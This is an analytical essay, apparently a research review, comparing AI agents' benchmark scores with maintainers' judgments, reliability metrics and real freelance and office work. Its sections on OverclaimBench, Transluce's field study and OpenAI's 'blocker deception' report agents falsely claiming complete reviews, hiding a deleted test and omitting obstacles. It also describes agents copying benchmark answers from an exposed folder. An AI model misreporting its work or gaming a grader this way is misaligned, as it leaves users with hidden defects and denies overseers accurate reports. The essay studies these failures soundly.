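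The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had core failures. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, objected in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that good style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. That is partly true, and it is why METR needed a baseline. But METR also asked the maintainers to rate each patch's progress toward being mergeable, and counted any patch above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard. The agents' success rate was still only about half their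 test score, so maintainers' fussiness over final details can't explain most of the gap.

The agents also had just one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the patch. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are fundamentally incapable of mergeable work. A patch that needs one round of comments may still save a user a lot of time. The study measured how often the first draft was good enough, and this was less often than many people infer from a score of 60%.

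### Same patches, different judge

METR compared test results with reviewers' verdicts on the same patches, so harder or less familiar tasks can't explain the gap. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, because an agent that reproduced the maintainers' own fix from memory would pass the tests and would probably do about as well in review as the human patches did. The remaining explanation is that reviewers also judge what the tests leave out, including readability, the project's conventions and bugs in places that no test reaches.

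For the same reason, the study can't show whether developers tuned their agents to the tests. Tests that don't measure readability would leave a gap even for an untuned agent, and METR had no untuned agent for comparison, so it couldn't tell whether tuning widens the gap.

METR notes in a footnote to the study that Epoch AI's scaffold tends to give lower scores than developers report for the same models. METR thinks this may be because Epoch has done less to optimize its scaffold for the benchmark, and guesses that a better scaffold would raise test scores and merge rates about equally. Having maintainers also review patches from the developers' own scaffolds would show whether the higher scores come with more merges.

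### Is the gap growing?

METR is much less sure about the trend than about the level. Its corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, that difference is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend also varied by project. The gap widened for Sphinx and pytest but appeared to narrow for scikit-learn.

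Even if the gap is widening, newer agents' passing patches may be no worse than older ones'. METR's corrected and uncorrected trends together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and the corrected merge rate by about 18, so the gap widened by about 10. If maintainers had kept accepting 58% of passing patches, the merge rate would have risen by 16 points a year and the gap would have widened by 12. METR's trend is therefore about what we would expect if the quality of passing patches had stayed the same while their number grew. Test scores would still have overstated progress in points, but the trend is no evidence that developers were increasingly fitting agents to the tests.

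METR also converted both verdicts into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
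| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The last row comes from the same reviews as the 24-point gap, though it looks far worse. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short, and success falls only slowly as they get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate greatly shortens the task length at which success is 50%. Several of the horizons based on maintainers' reviews are also shorter than almost any task in the benchmark, so they are extrapolations. METR concludes that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but says its estimate of the difference in trend is too noisy to take seriously.

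Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same data, that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares METR's rising line with a flat one by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its merge rate from the others. The flat line predicted better, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129 for the rising line.

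This is too strong a conclusion from five models. The flat line typically misses by about 10 points and the rising one by about 11, which is hardly a difference. The flat line also beat a third option, a single jump in late 2024 followed by no change, which the blogger had thought fitted the chart best. If the test can't detect the jump the blogger sees in the data, it probably can't detect steady improvement either. The reanalysis does show that METR's data are compatible with no improvement in merge rates during 2025.

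On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out that METR's series mixes top models with cheaper ones, since three of the five are from Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line. The reader added that the series stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear step up. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the METR study, expects progress to close gaps of this size quickly, according to The Decoder. If capabilities double every three to six months, as he says, the maintainers' horizon would grow sevenfold in about 8 to 17 months. But the horizon measured by tests would grow too, so the score could still be misleading.

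### What happened with 2026 models

The follow-up studies with newer models each differ from METR's in more than who or what judges the solutions. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, come closest to METR's design, but they used software instead of people to assess quality. They ran an older and a newer model from each of two developers on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108, while DeepSeek's V3.2 solved 133 and its R1 solved 79. They then compared the patches on tasks that both of a developer's models had solved, using two programs that look for security flaws and hard-to-maintain code.

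The newer model in each pair solved more tasks, but on the tasks that both models solved, neither program found a significant difference in how clean their solutions were. This fits the idea that the quality of passing patches had stayed about the same. It is weak evidence, though, because most of one program's comparisons were exact ties. Such programs can also miss problems that a maintainer would notice, such as a fix made in the wrong file.

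Cognition, the maker of Devin, turned maintainers' standards into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects. For each task, the maintainer listed faults that would block a merge, any one of which gives a patch a score of zero, and lesser faults that only lower the score. Tests check for some of these faults, and a language model judges others, such as poor readability.

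In one task, the agent must create a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output is the same either way, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. The maintainer blocks it because the first line would be separated from the rest if someone later changed where the function prints.

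Opus 4.8 had the highest score at launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Unlike METR's agents, it had received each project's guidelines on style and testing, so clear instructions don't fully solve the problem. But Cognition designed the tasks to be hard, so we can't tell how much of the low score comes from their difficulty and how much from the stricter judging. Cognition also sells coding agents, and benefits from a benchmark that makes quality the next thing companies compete on.

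*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied what developers accepted in their own projects. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua followed the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

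The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, in which 1,208 developers switched by choice. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Hua suspects that the older models could already do most of the work developers gave them.

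These merges mean something quite different from METR's. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait was under half an hour. Hua's developers accepted nearly everything, as people often do in a project that only they work on. METR's maintainers turned down a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so the same patch could easily satisfy one group and not the other.

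The merge rate also had little room to rise. Before Fable 5's release, about 7% of its future users' pull requests went unmerged. Fable 5 failed about a third fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Opus 4.8. If it had also cut unmerged pull requests by a third, the merge rate would have risen by about 2.6 points, well within Hua's interval. The interval for the upgrades is tighter and leaves almost no room for a gain. But developers abandon some pull requests for reasons that no model can fix, and a fault in Claude Code affected the week after one of the releases. The merge rate also doesn't measure how long the work took or how much correcting the developer did before merging, so a better model could have saved its users time without changing it.

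## Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

An average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. One measure of this consistency is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers.

But pass^k also rises when an agent becomes more capable. If an agent's chance of success on every task went up from 80% to 90%, its pass^5 would go from 33% to 59%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore designed reliability measures that wouldn't automatically rise with accuracy.

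### A score for each kind of reliability

They chose twelve metrics, divided among consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These are the main ones, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What the researchers do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times and note the share $p$ of successes | Average of $(2p-1)^2$ |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions and compare the new accuracy $A'$ with the original $A$ | $\min(A'/A,\,1)$ |
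| Predictability | Ask the agent for its confidence $c$ after each task, and set $y=1$ for a success and $y=0$ for a failure | $1-\text{average of }(c-y)^2$ |
| Safety | Have a language model check each transcript for broken rules | Share of tasks with no violation |

The predictability score rewards an agent whose stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks scores 0.80 if it always reports 100% confidence, and 0.84 if it always reports 80%. In both cases its confidence is the same for every task, so users can't tell which tasks it is more likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Assigning confidence at random would give a score of about 0.5.

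Other metrics measure whether the agent takes the same steps each time, how much its costs vary, and how well it handles tool failures. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The February 2026 preprint reports tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months. The tests used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 were left out because an earlier review had found errors in them.

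### Accuracy up 21 points a year, reliability up 3

On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by only 0.03, according to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a causaLens blog post about the preprint. Reliability improved more on τ-bench, though Rabanser and colleagues call those gains moderate. They suggest that it is easier for agents to behave consistently with a fixed set of tools than when searching the open web.

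The preprint's consistency formula contained a mistake that could have hidden some progress. It gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so an agent that improved from three successes to four got no credit. Under the corrected formula, which the table uses, that improvement raises the task's score from 0.04 to 0.36.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, describes this correction and several repairs to the GAIA test. The answers had been in a folder that the agent could open, and some agents went straight to a website that hosts a copy of them. An agent that copies the answer on every run looks both accurate and consistent. Missing software also made agents fail every task that came with an Excel file, and the formula counts five failures out of five as perfect consistency.

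The updated results cover 24 months and 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The new models are noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't cover the models that came out later in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

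Reliability also improved unevenly. Recent models break fewer rules, and their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. They have improved much less at getting the same result every time and recognizing their own failures. The most accurate agent on the tracker solves 80.0% of tasks and has a predictability score of 0.81, which would have been higher if it had reported 80% confidence on every task. Its discrimination score, which measures how well its confidence separates successes from failures, is 0.54, barely above guessing.

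Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. They also found that many agents handle a broken tool well but do worse when someone rephrases the request.

These trends are less certain than they might seem from the number of runs. Repeating 26 tasks five times shows how much an agent varies on those tasks, but not how it would do on others. The researchers used a single scaffold of their own for each benchmark and did not use products such as Claude Code or Codex, which might make an agent steadier. They also ran most models at the least random setting, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

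### Comparing two different scales

A 21-point gain in accuracy and a 3-point gain in reliability aren't directly comparable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay about the study, admit that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. They calculate that agents would be fully reliable in three years if reliability kept rising at its current rate. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

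If that is right, we should compare the share of the remaining shortfall that agents have eliminated, and do so for accuracy as well. The tracker's figures allow a rough version of this comparison, using the five least accurate agents and the five most accurate:

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Reduction in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 44% |

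Accuracy differs almost four times as much as reliability when measured in points, but only one and a half times as much when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score. Reliability still lags, but a large part of the apparent gap comes from the choice of scale. Robustness also has little room to improve, since every agent already scores between 0.84 and 0.99.

Other features of the scores make reliability look better than it is. About 70% of the difference in overall reliability between the two groups comes from predictability, which can rise with accuracy even if agents get no better at judging their own limits. For example, an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Consistency differs by only 0.05 between the groups.

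Consistency also depends partly on accuracy. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, because it fails most tasks every time. As an agent improves enough to solve half its tasks, it will probably become less consistent, because it will solve many of them only some of the time. Consistency could therefore fall and then rise even if its overall trend looks flat.

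Rabanser and colleagues accept in principle that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. But they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks in a row.

### Reviews with unopened files

Users can work around an unreliable agent if it tells them when it has fallen short. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests whether agents do this. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent must review a set of files, such as a billing service's code before a security audit or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files are short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers asked the agents to describe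 what they had reviewed, then compared those reports with records of what the agents had opened.

They counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The next table shows the results for seven of the 12 agents, each with 100 runs:

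| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, so the false reports could do harm. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

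Stronger models misled users less often, mostly because they did more of the work. Sonnet 5 misled its user in 62 of 100 runs and Fable 5 in 40, largely because Fable 5 more often opened every file. When Fable 5 left files unopened, it still misled the user three-quarters of the time. Similarly, when Smyth and colleagues required agents to share the work with helper agents, the agents opened more of the files, but among the reviews that remained incomplete, Claude models misled users more often than when they worked alone.

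The two-thirds figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They tested no older generation of models, so OverclaimBench can't show whether honest reporting has improved more slowly than accuracy.

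### False reports outside the benchmark

Serious cases look much rarer in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the AI research lab Transluce, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In the study's example, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests but didn't mention deleting one it couldn't convert. The 2% excludes milder cases, and many of the sessions may have involved short tasks that an agent could easily finish.

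When users do catch a false report, they lose time. Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined reports that agents later admitted were wrong, most often because the agent had overstated its success. Sorting out each one took the user an average of 4.3 more messages and about 13 minutes.

Errors that nobody catches can spoil later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 95% of the requests when given them separately, but only 51% when given them in a chain. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, and requests that built on a missed mistake failed about twice as often. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Telling an agent once that it had failed a request, and letting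 it try one repair, raised the share of chained requests completed from 51% to 59%.

Newer models don't always report problems better than older ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the company's November 2026 models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced the omissions, so the models can evidently report obstacles when told to.

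### Is benchmark tuning to blame?

Tuning for average accuracy would produce roughly this pattern. Most agent benchmarks give no credit for steady costs or honest reports, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort can shift from unmeasured work to measured work.

But agents could have the same faults even if no developer had ever looked at a benchmark. In reinforcement learning, an attempt often gets a single reward at the end. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that skips half the files and claims to have read them all can get as high a reward as one that read them all, and may get a higher one than an agent that admits it stopped early. Smyth and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their results, but say they haven't tested it. They point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

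OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet they misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Either the new training was too limited to carry over to long reviews, or something else also encourages false reports.

Training that rewards single successes explains agents' false reports better than it explains their inconsistency. It raises an agent's chance of success on the tasks it practices, and as that chance approaches 100%, the agent also becomes consistent on them. Inconsistency is more likely to remain on tasks the agent hasn't practiced or can barely do.

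*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that training, benchmarks and product metrics all push agents to carry on when they should stop and ask. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, an agent that takes extra steps to check its work risks hitting the step limit and getting no credit. Benchmarks are therefore part of the cause even if no developer tunes to a particular one. However, benchmarks don't always favor action. The paper also cites a finding that an agent giving only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, more than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

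The uneven progress also suggests that developers improve some qualities that benchmarks rarely reward. Leaderboards seldom rank agents by how well they follow rules or how accurately they state their confidence, yet agents have improved noticeably at both. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers worked on these deliberately, but can't confirm it. If they did, consistency may lag because it is harder to improve or because fewer developers have tried.

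An experiment with four copies of one model could separate these explanations. A developer would train two copies in environments that resemble a benchmark and two in unrelated environments. In each pair, the developer would reward one copy for single successes and the other for succeeding on all five attempts at a task and reporting honestly. Training would continue until all four were equally accurate on the same held-out tasks, so that their reliability could be compared without weighing it against accuracy. If the copies from benchmark-like environments were less reliable under both kinds of reward, the cause would be tuning. If reliability depended only on the reward, the cause would be how developers grade attempts.

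Outsiders can't train a frontier model four times, but they could compare an older agent with a newer one at equal accuracy by giving the newer agent harder tasks. If both solved 70% of their tasks and the newer one was no more consistent and no better at recognizing its failures, its extra capability would have let it do harder work without making it more dependable at the limit of what it can do.

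## How much real work do high-scoring agents complete?

Even an inconsistent agent can be worth paying for if it often finishes the job. The Remote Labor Index tests this by giving agents freelance projects that clients have already paid professionals to complete, and comparing the results. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the top score had risen to about 16%, which still leaves most projects below the standard a paying client would expect.

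### 240 freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that freelancers had sold. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and roughly $600 each. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges compare this with the professional's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

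The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes three of the projects. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone, delivered as a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement to accompany a voiceover they supplied for a tree-care company. A third sent a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier agents had, but its rounded prongs looked low-effort. The center says none of Fable 5's three deliverables would pass as finished work.

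Poor quality was the most common problem when the index launched, affecting 45.6% of the failures. Incomplete or malformed work, such as a video that stopped too early, affected 35.7%. About 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, as when a house looked different from one view to the next. Some deliverables had several of these problems.

This table shows the published results, with the number of projects worked out from the percentages:

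| Model or agent | Projects at professional standard | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 1.25% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.08% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 2.50% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 7 | 2.92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, but the center has since listed it as 15.8% on its page. The difference is too small to matter, since chance alone could move a result from 240 projects by 4 or 5 percentage points either way. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably too large to be luck, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

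Epoch AI, which also reviews other organizations' benchmarks, labels the index "Not enough info" because its reviewers lacked the information to judge the benchmark's quality. The label doesn't imply that they found faults.

### Newer models or a better setup?

The sixfold rise comes from both better models and the Center for AI Safety's improvements to the setup. Opus 4.6, the previous leader, had run in Anthropic's Claude Cowork scaffold. The center ran the newer Anthropic models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and gave each a tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs. The agents worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one.

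The center also added a critic, a second agent that opens the deliverable, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The center added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, which fits the false reports that Smyth and colleagues found. The center says the critic improves results but doesn't report by how much. It also didn't publish a run of an older model with the new setup.

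The new setup probably accounts for no more than ten of the 28 projects by which Fable 5 beat Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 used the same scaffold as Fable 5 but completed 18 fewer projects, so the scaffold alone can't explain that gap. Fable 5 did have a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, but the center raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more per token, so the extra money didn't necessarily buy more work. The remaining ten projects are the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, which combines a newer model with the new setup. This rough estimate assumes that Opus 4.8 is at least as capable as Opus 4.6 and that the setup helps all models equally, though a stronger model might make better use of a critic's comments.

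Customers can use the stronger setup too, but it may be expensive. If every project had reached Fable 5's $150 limit, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 acceptable results. Freelancers' work cost less, at about $600 per project on average. The true cost of using Fable 5 was lower than $36,000, since the center set the limits so that most projects wouldn't reach them. But a client would also have to identify the acceptable results.

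### Replacing the human judges

Paying people to judge 240 projects for every new model is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent instead. The agent opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted its pass mark until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as the human judges had. It then used the same pass mark for two newer models:

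| Work judged | Human judges accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5's bathroom project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of the redesigned room, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice this. Agents are still poor at operating 3D software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same things that an AI worker gets wrong. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking relative progress.

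The center built this judge and hadn't used it on these models before, so developers could hardly have tuned GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 to it. Yet its scores were roughly accurate for one set of models and more than twice as high as they should have been for the next. So the gap between automated scores and human judgments can widen even when models aren't tuned to the grader. More general tuning may still have contributed, because if developers train models using other AI judges, the models could learn to produce work that looks convincing to AI judges in general.

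### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on tasks from its own work, where the judges know exactly what they want. In a first attempt in February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough to use in practice. The agents failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes one in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas had to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. Atlas moved part of the text to one of them but handled the footnotes badly.

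Epoch expanded the test in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six models each attempted every task once, without human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

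In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch graded AI agents' work against the standards it applies to its own staff, using a rubric for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. But if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

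The agents did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. A user could fix the chart fairly quickly but might not notice the flaw in the experiment.

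Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task is a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but it also keeps the number of completed tasks near zero. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do should include the chart task as a success.

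Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. An agent can therefore lead on a broad range of benchmarks without being ready to take over well-understood office work from start to finish. A handful of tasks from one research organization are too few to show how agents would do in a hospital or a law firm.

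### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

Results are much better on OpenAI's GDPval, another test of professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts in each occupation compare an AI's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is 2.5%.

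Both figures give the share of work that judges rated at least as good as a professional's, so the gap isn't due to only one test having a pass mark. The tasks differ much more than the scoring. GDPval gives the model detailed instructions and the files it needs, and much of the work is documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. It includes some audio, video and design files, but these are far more common on the Remote Labor Index. There, an agent may have to build a 3D model, render it, check how it looks and deliver it in a format the client can open, and one unusable file can ruin the whole project.

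Scores also depend on how much context the instructions give. When OpenAI shortened GDPval's instructions so that the model had to work out more for itself, the model did worse. Epoch's agents had background material, but they had to find what was relevant and infer the house style from examples. Their weakness at open-ended tasks suggests that GDPval's detailed instructions account for part of its higher scores.

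The Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that agents did no worse on the longer ones, which makes length a less likely explanation for their failures. Current models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. For this reason, the center doesn't report time horizons like the ones METR calculated for coding.

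In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without further help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

The four tests ask different questions, which makes it misleading to line up their percentages:

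| Test | Work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many with 3D, video or audio files | Judges rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Research and design, with a new employee's context | The work meets every item on the rubric | None, with 65% of items met (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
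| GDPval | Well-specified tasks in 44 occupations | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 70.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave to agents | The agent finishes without help (estimated) | 46% |

OpenAI's 46% depends on which tasks its researchers chose to hand over. They had little reason to give an agent a task they expected it to fail, and leaving out such tasks would raise the success rate. As they came to trust the agents, they may also have given them harder work, which would lower it. The doubling since March could therefore understate or overstate the improvement. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem because every agent gets the same 240 projects, including some that a sensible client would not give to an AI.

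Any fixed selection of tasks can also be disputed. GDPval covers occupations chosen to represent the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake for tracking frontier models, because AI's impact is so uneven and many jobs can't justify the cost of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. Such a test may be better for tracking the most capable agents, but employers are better served by tasks that resemble their staff's work.

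An agent could score high on these tests and still be unable to replace a worker. In a February 2026 report summarized on Longterm Wiki, Brand and Burnham argue that progress on benchmarks of economically valuable work should correlate with usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A freelancer, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and handle changes to the brief.

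### Steady progress behind a pass mark

A strict pass mark can make steady improvement look like no progress for a long time and then like a sudden leap. Suppose that every project has ten requirements and the client accepts only work that meets all ten. If an agent has a chance $q$ of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it completes a share $q^{10}$ of its projects. This table shows what happens as the agent improves by 10 points at a time:

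| Requirements met | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first 10-point improvement raises the completion rate by only about 2 points, while the last raises it by 65. An agent that meets 65% of the requirements would complete 1.3% of its projects, so Epoch's top-scoring agents could easily meet two-thirds of the rubric and still complete none of the 11 tasks.

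In the same example, the completion rate rises from 2.5% to 15.8% when the share of requirements met rises from about 69% to 83%. The best agents on the Remote Labor Index may therefore have been closer to professional quality when the index launched than their 2.5% completion rate suggests, and may have improved less since then than the sixfold increase suggests. Another 14-point gain in the share of requirements met would raise the completion rate to about 75%. This isn't a forecast, because real projects vary in the number and difficulty of their requirements.

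When some requirements are much harder than others, the automation rate may not rise sharply until agents can meet the hardest ones. Hong and colleagues caution that the agents' 65% may reflect success on the easier rubric items. For instance, agents can suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning them into workable experiments. If seven of the ten requirements are easy and three are very hard, an agent could improve from meeting half of the easy ones to meeting all of them. Its average would double from 35% to 70%, but it still wouldn't complete a single project.

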